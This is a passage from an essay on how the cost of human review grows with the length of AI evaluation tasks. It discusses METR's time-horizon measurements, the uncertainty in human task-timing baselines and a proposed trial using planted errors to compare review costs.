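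There may not be enough qualified reviewers to hire, even if the budget is large and the benefits of checking keep pace with the costs. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money the organisation has raised. Burnham told the podcast that mathematicians can write problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems in parallel, but that he reviews all of them himself. If a benchmark has 100 tasks of 64 hours each, checking every task three times takes 19,200 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. A narrow field may not have ten qualified people, and those it has may ask for more than $150 an hour.

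### Long tasks that nobody has timed

The same shortage affects the scale on which METR measures capability. In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite to 228 tasks, and the number that should take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The number of these long tasks for which METR had measured how long people took fell from 6 to 5. It estimated the times for the other 26.

The cost of timing people explains part of this. If three people each spend eight hours on each of the 26 tasks, at $150 an hour, the bill is $93,600. For 64-hour tasks, it would be about $750,000. The builder also has to find people who can finish the tasks. A failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, but the builder learns only that the person needed more time or couldn't do the task at all.

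By November, METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. In METR's report on this update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If people can't time the longest tasks, an evaluator can't be sure how long the tasks a new model completes would take a person, or how many hours to budget for checking them.

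In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR averaged only the times of people who succeeded, treated that average as exact, and used rough estimates where no one had succeeded. Including failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low.

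In the checking example, that error means that a set of tasks the builder believes takes 64 hours might take anywhere from 28 to 147 hours. Checking it three times would then cost between $1.25 million and $6.6 million.

The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than their level. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves every model's horizon by the same factor. However, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most capable people, which would affect the growth rate. If those people work twice as fast as the people who did the short tasks, a task they finished in 64 hours would have taken the others 128, and models that have reached it have gone through one more doubling than METR's trend shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who did which tasks, which could be used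 to test this.

### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether checking costs grow faster than task length, builders would have to record each task's length, the hours each reviewer spent on it and the errors each reviewer found. They should plant some errors in the answers, because otherwise a rushed review of a long answer would look like a saving. They also have to compare the costs of reaching the same level of quality, such as one remaining error in 20 answers.

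A small trial could start with 20 tasks that take one hour and 20 that take eight. If checking takes as long as doing the task, three reviewers would need a total of 540 hours and cost $81,000. The builder could use the share of planted errors they caught to work out how many reviewers each length requires, and so how much a checked answer costs. If the eight-hour answers cost eight times as much as the one-hour answers, cost is proportional to length. A ratio near 12.8 would fit the calculation with a constant error rate, and a ratio well below eight would mean that reviewers can check long answers without redoing all the work.

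The trial should cover several fields, since long programs with good tests and long historical arguments will probably give different ratios. It should also let reviewers use AI on a random half of the tasks. If AI saves 50% of the time on short tasks and 80% on long ones, the gap in cost shrinks from eightfold to 3.2-fold. If it saves 50% on both, every answer becomes cheaper to check but the ratio stays the same. Builders would need to repeat the trial as models improve and as 64-hour tasks become common, because a ratio measured between one-hour and eight-hour tasks may not hold for longer ones.

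Estimating an evaluation's benefits requires different evidence from estimating its cost. Developers, governments and customers could record which decisions they changed because of the evaluation, such as delaying a release or choosing another model, and whether a cheaper test would have led them to the same decision.
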